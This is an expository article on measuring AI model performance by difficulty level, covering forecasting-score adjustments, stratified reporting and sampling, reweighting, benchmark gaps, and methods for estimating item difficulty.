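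Some of that third comes from luck in the outcomes. Suppose the market gives an event a 90% chance, which is correct, and a cautious forecaster says 70%. If the event happens, the market's error is 0.01 and the forecaster's is 0.09. If it doesn't, they are 0.81 and 0.49. Between the two outcomes, the market's error rises by 0.80 and the forecaster's by 0.40, so $\lambda$ is 0.5 for this question. Subtracting the market's error from the forecaster's still gives the right answer on average, because the expected adjusted score is 0.04, the square of the forecaster's 20-point mistake. A low $\lambda$ therefore partly reflects cautious forecasts, and it overstates the bias that comes from the choice of questions.

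Dominus's second test sorts 423,396 forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%, which is known before the outcome. The average forecaster did best relative to the market on the most uncertain questions. The difference between the most and least favorable groups was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market, so a forecaster who happened to get many uncertain questions would gain a real advantage.

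The superforecasters don't seem to have had that advantage. Among the 90 entries that were not significantly worse than the market, the groups differed by only 0.013. Dominus applied these entries' results to the mix of questions the superforecasters answered, which had more questions of middling uncertainty and fewer near-certain ones than the whole pool. The effects nearly cancelled. The mix raised the expected adjusted score by 0.0006 (higher is worse), so correcting for it moves the superforecasters' score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

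A cruder calculation is less reassuring. The market's average error was 0.1003 on the superforecasters' 57 questions and 0.0769 on the whole pool. With a $\lambda$ of 0.67, the harder set would have improved their adjusted score by about 0.33 × 0.0234 ≈ 0.008, nearly half of their margin. That is probably too high, because strong forecasters stay closer to the market than average ones and the 0.67 includes the effect of luck. Both estimates are small compared with the statistical uncertainty from having only 57 questions, which gives an interval 0.034 wide. Neither calculation covers the dataset questions, which make up the other half of the overall score and depend on the chain of AI models between 2024 and now.

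### The human reference and its critics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) relies on this comparison. Its one-sided test of the hypothesis that Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which is compatible with equal accuracy. The Institute says its results support parity better than an AI lead. It also says the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

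Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the reference itself because the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. The company also points out that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Its argument about teams is reasonable, and a stronger human group would have set a higher bar. But this shows only that the score compares AI systems with one group working under particular conditions, not that the adjustment is wrong. Good Judgment's earlier critique adds that developers can now study the dataset questions, whose format and sources were new to the humans in 2024.

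The prediction platform Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
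| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Question difficulty cancels within each season, so this result doesn't depend on a market price or on a chain of older models. It is consistent with ForecastBench's finding that the best AI systems and strong human forecasters now perform at a similar level.

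## Reporting results by difficulty level

Paired comparisons, ability scales and reference performers all end in one number for each model or each pair of models. For models A and B in the earlier example, no single number can settle which is better, because A is better on easy items and B on hard ones. If easy items make up a share $p$ of a set, A's lead in points is

$$5p - 10(1-p) = 15p - 10.$$

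The lead falls from 5 points when every item is easy to −10 when every item is hard, and it changes sign when two thirds of the items are easy. Benchmark designers therefore determine which model scores higher through their mix of easy and hard items, usually without meaning to.

An average score also hides how a model performs at each difficulty level. On a benchmark of 60 easy and 40 hard items, model A scores 69% by solving 95% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones. A model that solved 75% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones would also score 69%, although it would solve twice as many hard items as A.

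In stratified reporting, the evaluator publishes each model's result at every difficulty level, with the number of items in each. Readers then weight the levels to match their own target mix. From the same table, a company with mostly routine requests would choose A, and a research group with mostly hard problems would choose B. A single average would not support both choices, because readers cannot recover the results by level from it. The method needs no logistic curve, human baseline or market price, but its levels must reflect real differences in difficulty.

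### How much the mix can distort a comparison

Sun and colleagues worked out in general how far a mismatched difficulty mix can distort a comparison between two models. They place every item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). A benchmark's items, weighted equally, form a distribution $\nu_B$ on this scale. A user may care about a different, continuous distribution $\mu$. Let $\Delta(z)$ be the gap between the two models on items of difficulty $z$. The gap on the benchmark, $D_B$, is the average of $\Delta$ over $\nu_B$, and the gap the user cares about, $D_\mu$, is its average over $\mu$.

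The mismatch between the two distributions is their Wasserstein distance $W_1$. This is the smallest average distance that items would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose $\Delta$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of difficulty. Moving an item by a distance $d$ then changes the gap on it by at most $Ld$, and averaging over the items gives

$$|D_B - D_\mu| \le L\,W_1(\nu_B, \mu).$$

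If the gap on the target mix is larger than $L\,W_1$, the benchmark must put the two models in the right order.

In the example of A and B, suppose the easy items are at difficulty 0.25, the hard ones are at 0.75, and the gap changes linearly between them. A's lead falls from 5 points to −10 over half of the scale, so $L$ is 30 points per unit. Turning the 80/20 set into the 50/50 set means moving 30% of the items by 0.5, a distance of 0.15. The bound is 30 × 0.15 = 4.5 points, which equals the change from A's 2-point lead to B's 2.5-point lead. Because B's lead on the 50/50 target is smaller than 4.5 points, the bound can't rule out the reversal that occurs here.

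The bound is hard to use because nobody knows $L$ in advance. Estimating $L$ takes both models' results at several difficulty levels, and an evaluator who has those results can calculate the gap on the target mix directly. Random variation in the models' answers adds a term, $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/(nk)}$, for $n$ items, $k$ runs of each item and a confidence of $1-\delta$. With 100 items, one run and 95% confidence, this term is 27 points, far more than the gap between most neighboring models. The theorem is more useful as a reason to publish results by level than as a check on a particular leaderboard.

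#### The uniform default

Evaluators often have no target mix of difficulties in mind. For this case, Sun and colleagues suggest a uniform mix, with items spread evenly from easiest to hardest. Suppose one model is better than another by a known average amount across the difficulty scale, but nobody knows where on the scale the advantage lies. They prove that the uniform mix is the only one that guarantees a measured lead at least as large as that average.

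Suppose one model scores 20 points higher than another on one half of the difficulty scale and the same on the other half. If both halves have equal weight, its overall lead is 10 points, whichever half the advantage is on. If the easy half has 80% of the weight, the lead is 16 points when the advantage is on the easy half and only 4 when it is on the hard half.

Sun and colleagues regard a skewed benchmark as a problem only when the skew doesn't match the purpose of the evaluation, and they don't present the uniform mix as the best choice in general. The scale also poses a problem. Stretching one end of it keeps the items in order but changes which sets of items count as evenly spread, as in Lewis's objection to Epoch AI's intervals. The normalization adds to this problem. It puts each benchmark's easiest item at 0 and its hardest at 1, so one extremely hard item pushes all the others toward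 the easy end and makes the benchmark look skewed.

### Gaps in the difficulty range

A benchmark can also have no items in part of the difficulty range. Let $G$ be the width of the widest such gap. Sun and colleagues consider a model that improves by at least some amount over a stretch of width $w$, and ask whether a statistical test on the benchmark could detect the improvement. If $w \le G$, the improvement could fall entirely inside the gap. The results would then have the same distribution before and after it, so no test with a 5% false-positive rate can guarantee more than a 5% chance of detection, however many times the evaluator repeats the runs. If $w > G$, at least one item must lie in the improved stretch, and a test will almost surely detect the change with enough repeated runs.

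Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for their 25 benchmarks with a one-parameter model and measured the distance from a uniform mix and the largest gap. The table gives a selection.

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from uniform mix | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
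| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| SWE-bench-Mini (software bugs) | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 |

Besides the ten skewed benchmarks mentioned earlier (distance of at least 0.10), Sun and colleagues found eight with a gap of at least 0.10. Only HumanEval is on both lists. The skewed benchmarks all have more than 160 items, while six of the eight with large gaps have 50 or fewer. Adding items of the same kind would therefore fill the gaps but not correct the skew. The count of eight is less certain than the count of ten, because uncertainty in the difficulties gives the largest gap a standard deviation of 0.017 to 0.041, and two of the eight have gaps below 0.12.

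The theorem about gaps describes a worst case, in which an improvement stops abruptly at the edges of the gap. A real improvement probably fades gradually. Suppose a model gains 20 points in the middle of AIME24's largest gap, and the gain changes by at most 1 point per 0.01 of difficulty. The nearest items are about 0.09 away, so the model still gains at least 11 points on them. But a gain of 11 points on two items out of 30 raises the average by only 0.7 points. In small benchmarks, averaging may hide as much progress as the gap does.

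#### Writing items to fill the gaps

To fill gaps in difficulty, Sun and colleagues built BenchFill, a program that rewrites existing items. It targets the middle of the largest gap and gives a language model four items of similar difficulty to rewrite, with other nearby items as a guide. The same 12 models used to set the original difficulties then attempt each new item. Their ability estimates stay fixed, so the new item's difficulty can be placed on the original scale without refitting. The best rewritten items become starting points for the next round, for up to eight rounds, and at least three people check the final item.

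The researchers added three items to each of eight benchmarks. This reduced the sum of the three largest gaps by 32.7% on average, compared with 17.5% for a simpler rewriting method with the same budget and 35.1% for ideally placed items. They also released longer versions of four competition mathematics tests, including AMC23, expanded from 40 items to 80, and AIME24, expanded from 30 to 50.

These figures probably make the method look slightly better than it is. BenchFill picks, from up to 128 candidates, the item whose estimated difficulty is closest to the target. Because each estimate has some error, the chosen item's true difficulty is likely to be further from the target than its estimate. Rewritten items also resemble the originals, so they may behave like clustered items. Adding new items changes the mix of items, so scores on the longer tests aren't comparable with scores on the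 old ones.

### Reweighting to a target mix

An evaluator with results by level can calculate the score for any target mix without running more items. Let $\pi_h$ be the share of level $h$ in the target mix, $n_h$ the number of items in that level and $\bar{y}_{mh}$ model $m$'s pass rate on them. The reweighted score and its standard error are

$$S_m^{\pi} = \sum_h \pi_h\,\bar{y}_{mh}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\sum_h \pi_h^2\,\frac{\bar{y}_{mh}(1-\bar{y}_{mh})}{n_h}}.$$

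Each item in level $h$ gets a weight of $\pi_h/n_h$. In the first example, this weighting turns A's 82% on the 80/20 set into 62.5% on B's 50/50 set. It works even though the two models took different items, as long as each level is equally hard in both sets.

Reweighting makes a score less precise when the benchmark has few items at a level that the target mix weights heavily. With 80 easy and 20 hard items, A's score reweighted to 50/50 has a standard error of 5.3 points, compared with 3.6 points if the benchmark had 50 items of each.

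Another way to change the difficulty mix is to discard items. Sun and colleagues pruned eight mathematics benchmarks toward a uniform mix of difficulties and compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the average score on the other seven. The average Kendall correlation rose from 0.802 to 0.848, while random pruning to the same size left it at 0.801. With 12 models there are 66 pairs, so the gain means that the two rankings ordered about one and a half more pairs the same way per benchmark. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where about seven more pairs agreed. Three of the eight benchmarks didn't improve. This suggests that the difficulty mix seriously distorts some rankings and barely affects many others.

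#### Items that the benchmark left out

Neither method can restore a level that the benchmark doesn't contain. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, writes the gap between two models over everything a claim covers as

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} = (1-W)\,\Delta_O + W\,\Delta_U,$$

where $W$ is the share of items that the benchmark excludes, $\Delta_O$ is the gap on the items it kept and $\Delta_U$ is the gap on the excluded ones. The order reverses if the leader does worse on the excluded items than on the kept ones, relative to its rival, by more than $|\Delta_O|/W$. If a model leads by 2 points and the benchmark excludes a fifth of the items, the threshold is 10 points, so the rival would have to lead by more than 8 points on the excluded items. If the benchmark excludes half, a lead of just over 2 points is enough.

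Some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, exclude easy questions by design. A reader who wants to know how a model performs on ordinary questions can't find out by giving more weight to the easiest questions that remain.

Li tested the effect on WN18RR, a benchmark in which programs predict missing links between word meanings. Its creators had left out 71,094 of the 112,199 meanings that could serve as answers. Li put them back and compared six prediction methods in all 15 pairs, using the chance that a method ranks the right answer above a wrong one. The order changed in one pair, where DistMult led ConvE by 0.0057 on the original answers and trailed it by 0.0104 on the full set. The reversal disappeared when Li reweighted the restored meanings to match the original ones in number of links. Whether the restored meanings change the winner depends on the mix of meanings the user has in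 mind.

The choice of items can affect a ranking even when difficulty stays the same. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rebuilds benchmarks from different items while holding their subjects and easiness constant. According to Li's summary, nearly tied models from different families still changed places more often on these benchmarks than on random selections of items.

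### Fixing the mix in advance

Difficulty levels can also make a score more precise. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 items at random from a large pool that is 60% easy and 40% hard. By chance, the sample might contain 55 easy items or 65, and A's score would change with the mix. The evaluator can prevent this by drawing exactly 60 easy and 40 hard items, a method called stratified sampling.

The variance of a result splits into a part within levels and a part between them. If $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h^2$ are the mean and variance of A's results in level $h$, and $\mu$ is A's overall mean, then

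$$\sigma^2 = \sum_h \pi_h\,\sigma_h^2 + \sum_h \pi_h\,(\mu_h - \mu)^2.$$

For A, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on easy items and 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 on hard ones. The variance within levels is 0.6 × 0.0475 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.1125, and the variance between levels is 0.6 × 0.26² + 0.4 × 0.39² = 0.1014. Keeping the mix of easy and hard items fixed removes the variance between levels, which is nearly half of the total.

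| How the evaluator chooses 100 items | Standard error of A's score |
|---|---|
| At random from a pool with a 60/40 mix | 4.6 points |
| Exactly 60 easy and 40 hard | 3.4 points |
| 42 easy and 58 hard, reweighted to 60/40 | 3.1 points |

The last row uses Neyman allocation, which gives each level a number of items proportional to its share of the target mix times the standard deviation of its results. Hard items get more than their share because A's results on them vary more. *ReLE* (2026), an evaluation system for Chinese-language models, applies this rule with subject areas as the levels. It tests each model on a pilot sample of 5% of the items in each area to estimate the variances, then calculates how many more that model needs. This saves items, but models with different allocations take different items, so comparisons between them lose some of the benefit of pairing.

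*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) uses the same split of the variance to test changes to a search engine. It had been too expensive to have people judge enough searches at many levels, but using a language model as the judge made larger samples affordable.

A fixed mix of difficulty levels does much less to reduce the standard error of the gap between two models that take the same items. In the example, the standard error of the gap between A and B on 100 random items is 5.2 points, and fixing the mix lowers it only to 5.1. Comparing the models on the same items already removes most of the effect of difficulty. Fixing the mix removes only the variance caused by the gap changing between levels, from 5 points to −10, and that variance is small. Stratified sampling is therefore most useful when an evaluator needs one model's score by itself,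 for example to check it against a threshold.

#### A test on a working product

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tests stratification on an AI agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run, so the developers wanted to estimate the full score from fewer questions. She and Lin used 287 earlier runs to order the questions by difficulty, divided them into one level for each question they planned to run, and ran the middle question of each level. They then compared the estimates with the full scores of 287 later runs.

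| Questions run | Average error, random choice | Average error, difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 points | 2.65 points |
| 200 | 1.79 points | 1.40 points |
| 300 | 1.18 points | 0.99 points |

An adaptive test that estimated several abilities for each run did better, with an error of 1.03 points at 200 questions, but the developers adopted the difficulty levels because a fixed list of questions is simpler to operate. The same list also worked for five other families of agents without recalibration. The gains over random choice are modest, at 10% with 100 questions and 22% with 200. The setting was also favorable, because the same questions tend to be hard for successive versions of one agent.

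### The price of small levels

Dividing a benchmark into levels leaves fewer items in each. With 60 easy and 40 hard items, the standard error of A's overall score is 3.4 points, but on the hard level it is $\sqrt{0.21/40}$, or about 7 points. The 95% interval for A's 30% on hard items runs from 16% to 44%. B's 40% is inside that interval and only four items above A's score.

Pairing helps less within a difficulty level than across a whole benchmark, because difficulty varies less within a level and the models' results correlate less. If all the items in a level are equally hard, the results of A and B within it are independent and pairing gains nothing. In that case, an 80% chance of confirming A's 5-point lead on easy items would take about 430 easy items, and the same chance of confirming B's 10-point lead on hard items would take about 350 hard ones. A 100-item benchmark is far too small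 to show that A does better on easy items and B on hard ones.

An evaluator can instead test whether the gap between the models differs between levels. In the example, the gap changes by 15 points, with a standard error of 11.6 points for 60 easy and 40 hard items. About 470 items in the same proportions would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size. This single test needs fewer items, but it can't show which model is better at either level.

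Reporting more levels also creates more chances for a false positive. If two equally good models are compared at five levels, each at the 5% standard, there is a 23% chance that they will differ significantly on at least one. With ten models, the 45 pairs become 225 comparisons, and about 11 would be significant by luck if all the models were equal. The corrections for comparing many models apply here too, and they raise the difference needed for significance at each level even further.

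A developer can also quote the level on which its model does best. Naming the main comparison before running the evaluation and always publishing every level both limit this. Choosing informative items after seeing the results creates a similar problem. Li describes an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, in which no two neighboring entries among the top 30 were significantly different. When the entries were rescored on only the bugs that some but not all of the top 20 had fixed, the scores spread further apart and three neighboring pairs swapped places, but neighboring entries still did not differ significantly. The top 20 all had the same result on each dropped bug, so dropping these bugs changes the gap in points between any two of them but not the evidence that they differ, as with the trivial items in a paired comparison.

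### How benchmarks publish their levels

Epoch AI reports FrontierMath results on separate pages for Tiers 1–3 and for Tier 4, the hardest. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* covers 295 problems, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* covers 43. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Pooling the first three tiers hides differences among them but gives a more precise score.

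GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on an earlier version of FrontierMath show the trade-off between detail and precision. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model scored 50% on 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% on 48 problems in Tier 4, with standard errors of about 3 and 7 points. A single average would have been 48%, close to the score on the lower tiers, because Tier 4 made up only a seventh of the problems.

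OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to 28 of those 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI holds back the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI can access and 55% of the held-back ones. Epoch AI doesn't consider this difference statistically significant, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07. With so few items in a level, even a 30-point gap can be due to chance.

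Item errors also matter more in a level with few items. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 of the original 50. Of the remaining 43, the 41 private problems count toward the published scores, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's 98% score on FrontierMath Tier 4 in its opening paragraph, which corresponds to 40 of 41 problems. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that in September 2026 the model solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The hardest level had best separated strong models, but it now has a ceiling effect. Reporting results for every level at least shows where models still differ.

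Other benchmarks set their difficulty levels by how well the tested models perform. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, built CMiLBench, a test of Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, and tested 14 models on it. For items with right and wrong answers, the level depends on how many models were correct. An item that at most 2 models solved is "very hard", and one that at least 12 solved is "very easy". Average accuracy on these items therefore can't exceed 2/14, or 14%, in the hardest level, and must be at least 3/14, or 21%, in the next. The steady decline in accuracy from level to level is partly a result of this method.

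On CMiLBench, the commercial models' scores were 1.2 times those of the open models on easy items and 2.8 times on very hard ones, a difference that the average score doesn't show. But ratios tend to grow as scores approach zero. Scores of 12% and 4% have a ratio of 3 and a gap of 8 points, while scores of 90% and 75% have a ratio of 1.2 and a gap of 15 points. Readers need the scores themselves to tell whether the gap in points widens on harder items.

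*WorldMark* (2026), a benchmark for programs that generate video in response to a user's controls, publishes a separate table and ranking for each of three difficulty levels. The easy ranking leaves out two measures that don't apply at that level. One is how quickly the video responds to a change of command, which can't be measured because the easy level holds a single key throughout. A program's rank can therefore change between levels because the measures differ. The separate tables also show that difficulty affects some abilities more than others. From easy to hard, the average score for remembering a scene over the long term fell 35% across ten programs, from 62.3 to 40.5, while visual quality fell only 8.6%.

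*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) instead combines its five levels into one score. Models try to find inputs that crash a piece of software, and they earn points for up to three distinct crashes on each challenge. The benchmark then multiplies those points by a difficulty coefficient. The easiest level has 33 challenges and a coefficient of 1, for up to 33 × 3 × 1 = 99 points. The next has 9 challenges and a coefficient of 2, for up to 54 points. The easiest level has nearly four times as many challenges as the next but offers less than twice as many points. The coefficients change how much each level counts toward the score, and a user who wants different weights needs the results by level.

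*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports accuracy by difficulty level in an appendix. It sorts its 406 questions on Indian financial regulation by number of reasoning steps into 160 easy, 182 medium and 64 hard ones. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the 12 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, from 83.1% to 68.8%, a difference with a standard error of about 6.5 points. With only 64 hard questions, chance could produce some of the irregular patterns even if the difficulty labels were right.

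Publishing results by difficulty level also lets readers check whether the labels are accurate. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), models of all abilities did worse on medium questions than on hard ones. Giving extra weight to the "hard" questions on that benchmark would make the test easier.

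## Whether difficulty can be measured independently of the models compared

Results reported by difficulty level are only as reliable as the levels themselves. An evaluator can set the levels using labels from the items' authors, people's results, predictions from the items' text, or the pass rates of AI models. The first three don't depend on the models being compared, but they have mostly been worse than pass rates at predicting which items models fail. With pass rates, however, a careless evaluator may grade models on a difficulty scale derived from their own results.

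### Labels from the authors

In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, a specialist sorted the financial-regulation items into three difficulty levels by number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only 3 of the 12 models. Because three levels can be ordered six ways, labels unrelated to difficulty would produce a steady fall for about 2 of the 12. However, the hard level has so few items that chance could upset the order even if the labels did track difficulty.

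The type of task was a better guide to difficulty. Average accuracy was 91.5% on spotting contradictions between two passages, 84.0% on interpreting rules, 77.8% on questions of timing and 67.2% on calculations, and this order was largely the same across models. But "no" is the right answer to 53 of the 62 contradiction items, so a program that always answered "no" would score 85.5% on them. High accuracy on these items therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they are easy to solve.

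Counting several features at once seems to work better than a single label. For a benchmark of wireless engineering problems, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WirelessBench*, gave each item the index

$$D = \alpha r + \beta o + \gamma m,$$

where $r$ measures the number of reasoning steps, $o$ the complexity of the calculations and $m$ the number of knowledge domains or tools involved. The weights add up to 1. For textbook problems they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and tasks that require tools put more weight on $m$. The index correlated at 0.61, 0.58 and 0.67 with the share of models that failed each item in the benchmark's three parts, which means that it accounted for between a third and a little under half of the variation.

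These figures could be too high or too low. Language models helped write about 74% of the items as variations on existing problems, sometimes by adding constraints, which would tend to raise the step count and the failure rate together. But the panel of models was small, which makes the failure rate noisy and lowers the correlation.

### Human performance

Exam boards measure a question's difficulty by trying it on people. In *GAOKAO-Eval*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of difficulty carries over to AI models, using China's 2024 college entrance exam and models released before it. They rated the questions by combining annotators' judgments with pairwise comparisons by language models, and the ratings correlated at up to 0.94 with those of human experts. The models scored about as well on the last question of a paper as on the first, although the last was harder.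 A one-parameter curve fitted to the scores had an $R^2$ of −0.23, which means it predicted them worse than their average would have.

That result concerns models from mid-2024 and expert ratings, not examinees' own results. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis showed that human working times have been a better measure of difficulty for METR's tasks, at least for those that take people more than half an hour.

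Few benchmarks have enough human results to set difficulty levels. For the financial benchmark, one person with no background in finance or law answered 60 items and scored 80%. They did worst on calculations, with 9 of 16 correct, which were also the hardest type for the models. But one person's results give only a single pass or fail per item, which isn't enough to rank the items by difficulty.

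People's opinions about difficulty are noisy too. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people to compare pairs of questions. The majority agreed with EIP's difficulty scores 90% of the time, but the individuals whose results the paper lists did so only 37% to 74% of the time. These figures are compatible, because if each person were right about 63% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 20 would be right almost nine times in ten. An author's difficulty label is also one person's opinion, though usually a better-informed one.

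### Prediction from the text

If a program could predict an item's difficulty from its text, evaluators could set difficulty levels before testing any models. Paquin and Jain (2026) tried this in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* on all 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam. They first used the two-parameter model to estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of 1,000 models with downloadable weights, then tried to predict those estimates from the text of the questions.

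| What the prediction uses | Share of the variance in difficulty explained |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.6% |
| Nine features of the question's wording | 3.3% |
| Eight features of the answer options | 6.8% |
| Both sets of features | 8.1% |
| A text encoder reading the question and options | 12.7% |
| The question's subject alone | 13.5% |
| The encoder and the subject | 16.0% |

The nine features include the length of the longest chain of reasoning in the question, the rarity of its words and the density of names. The answer options mattered more than the wording of the question. A question is harder when its most tempting wrong option closely resembles the right one.

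The text encoder is a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, and a regression predicts the difficulty from those numbers. Its 12.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. Noise in the difficulties can't explain the low figure, because they were estimated very precisely from 1,000 models. Paquin and Jain treat the encoder's result as an upper limit on how well any method could predict difficulty from the text. That seems too strong, since they tested only one small general-purpose encoder. Predicting difficulty from only a question's subject, one of 57, works slightly better than using the encoder, which suggests that the encoder mostly recognizes subjects.

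Attempts to predict how hard exam questions are for people vary widely in accuracy. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reviews earlier attempts on medical licensing questions. One used 12,038 questions and reached a correlation of 0.32 between predicted and actual difficulty, and the winner of a 2024 competition reached 0.27. On 5,170 primary-school mathematics and reading questions, a method that had a language model rate each question on a list of expert-chosen features reached 0.87. Those questions run from kindergarten to fifth grade, so their difficulties are presumably spread much more widely, which makes prediction easier.

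#### Asking a language model

A simpler approach is to ask a language model how hard an item is. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, using questions from a college-admission test of reading and writing that were labeled easy, medium or hard. They measured agreement with the labels using a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes rating a hard item easy four times as much as rating it medium. The best result, from GPT-4.1, was 0.578. A small encoder trained on labeled questions from the same test reached 0.625. Both scores are the best of many settings on only 217 test questions, so they probably overstate performance somewhat, and the gap between them is small.

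Newer models did worse because they rated questions as too easy. At its default setting, GPT-5 rated 37 of the 65 hard questions easy, 28 medium and none hard. Its kappa was 0.198, and reducing its reasoning to the minimum raised this to 0.410. In a separate run on 1,338 questions, telling it to answer as a weak student raised the kappa from 0.136 to 0.433. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to a "curse of knowledge", meaning that a capable model can't predict what students would struggle with.

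The medical study found the same bias in current models. Xiong and colleagues asked 12 models to rate how hard questions were for examinees on a scale from 0 to 100, where the average should be near 50. GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings averaged 19 on one exam and 12 on another, and never went above 68. The models still ranked the questions moderately well. Claude Opus 5 did best, and its ratings had rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 with the examinees' results.

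The researchers then gave each model a guide to what makes such questions hard, which Claude Opus 5 had written from other questions with known difficulties. The ratings became more spread out, and most commercial models placed more questions in roughly the right fifth of the scale. But none of the five commercial models ranked the questions better than before. An evaluator can correct for a model that underrates difficulty by stretching the scale, but errors in the ranking are much harder to fix. These exams test only whether models can predict difficulty for people, and the college entrance results suggest that difficulty for AI models can be quite different.

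### The circularity of pass rates

The remaining source of difficulty estimates is the results of AI models themselves. These can mislead when the models being compared help define difficulty. As an extreme example, suppose models J and K are equally good, and each passes a random half of the items. If an evaluator calls an item hard when J failed it, J scores 0% on the hard items and 100% on the easy ones, while K scores about 50% on both. K seems to be much better at hard problems and J at easy ones, but only because J's results defined which items were hard.

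Using more models weakens the effect without removing it. Suppose the evaluator calls an item hard if most of a pool of $n$ models failed it, where $n$ is odd and all the models are equally good and pass a random half of the items. A member's own result decides an item's level only when the other $n-1$ models split evenly. Its expected score on the hard items is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}.$$

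| Models in the pool | Pool member's score on "hard" items | Score of an equally good model outside the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 11 | 38% | 50% |
| 101 | 46% | 50% |

Equally good models in the pool all receive the same penalty, so comparisons between them stay fair. Comparisons become unfair when someone adds a new model to an old leaderboard. With a pool of 11, the new model appears to be 12 points better on hard items than equally good models in the pool, and 12 points worse on easy ones. The effect is smaller when items really do differ in difficulty, because even splits are then rarer. CMiLBench's difficulty levels come from the results of the 14 models it tested, so a fifteenth model would have this advantage on the benchmark's hardest items.

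#### Ways to break the circle

An evaluator can avoid the circularity of pass rates by computing them on calibration models, meaning models that are not part of the comparison. J's failures then don't affect which items count as hard. The calibration models need to be separate from J, because a version of J fine-tuned for another purpose will tend to fail the same items. The 1,000 models used to estimate the MMLU difficulties include only 869 distinct ones, which fall into 50 combinations of family and size.

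Held-out runs are a remedy that takes less compute. The evaluator runs J twice, sets the difficulty levels from the first run and scores the second. If J failed the hard items by chance in the first run, it scores about 50% on them in the second, as it should. If J fails the same items every time because it lacks a particular skill, it scores 0% again. Held-out runs therefore remove the effect of chance but not the model-by-item interaction, whereas separate calibration models remove both.

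Evaluators can also fix the difficulties in advance. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe calibrating the items on a first group of models, then scoring the ability of later models on that fixed scale. She and Lin's fixed list of questions for a data-analysis agent worked in much the same way.

However, fixed difficulty estimates go out of date. Paquin and Jain calibrated MMLU separately on 99 early models, such as Llama 2, and 606 later ones, such as Llama 3. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.83. Sampling noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.97, so some questions had become easier or harder relative to the rest. Refitting with every release avoids this but brings back the circularity and changes old scores.

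### How many calibration models are enough

With enough models, calibration gives very precise difficulty estimates for the population those models come from. When Paquin and Jain split their 1,000 models at random into two halves and calibrated MMLU on each, the difficulties correlated at 0.99. This doesn't show that a different population would give the same difficulties, because both halves drew on the same few dozen model families.

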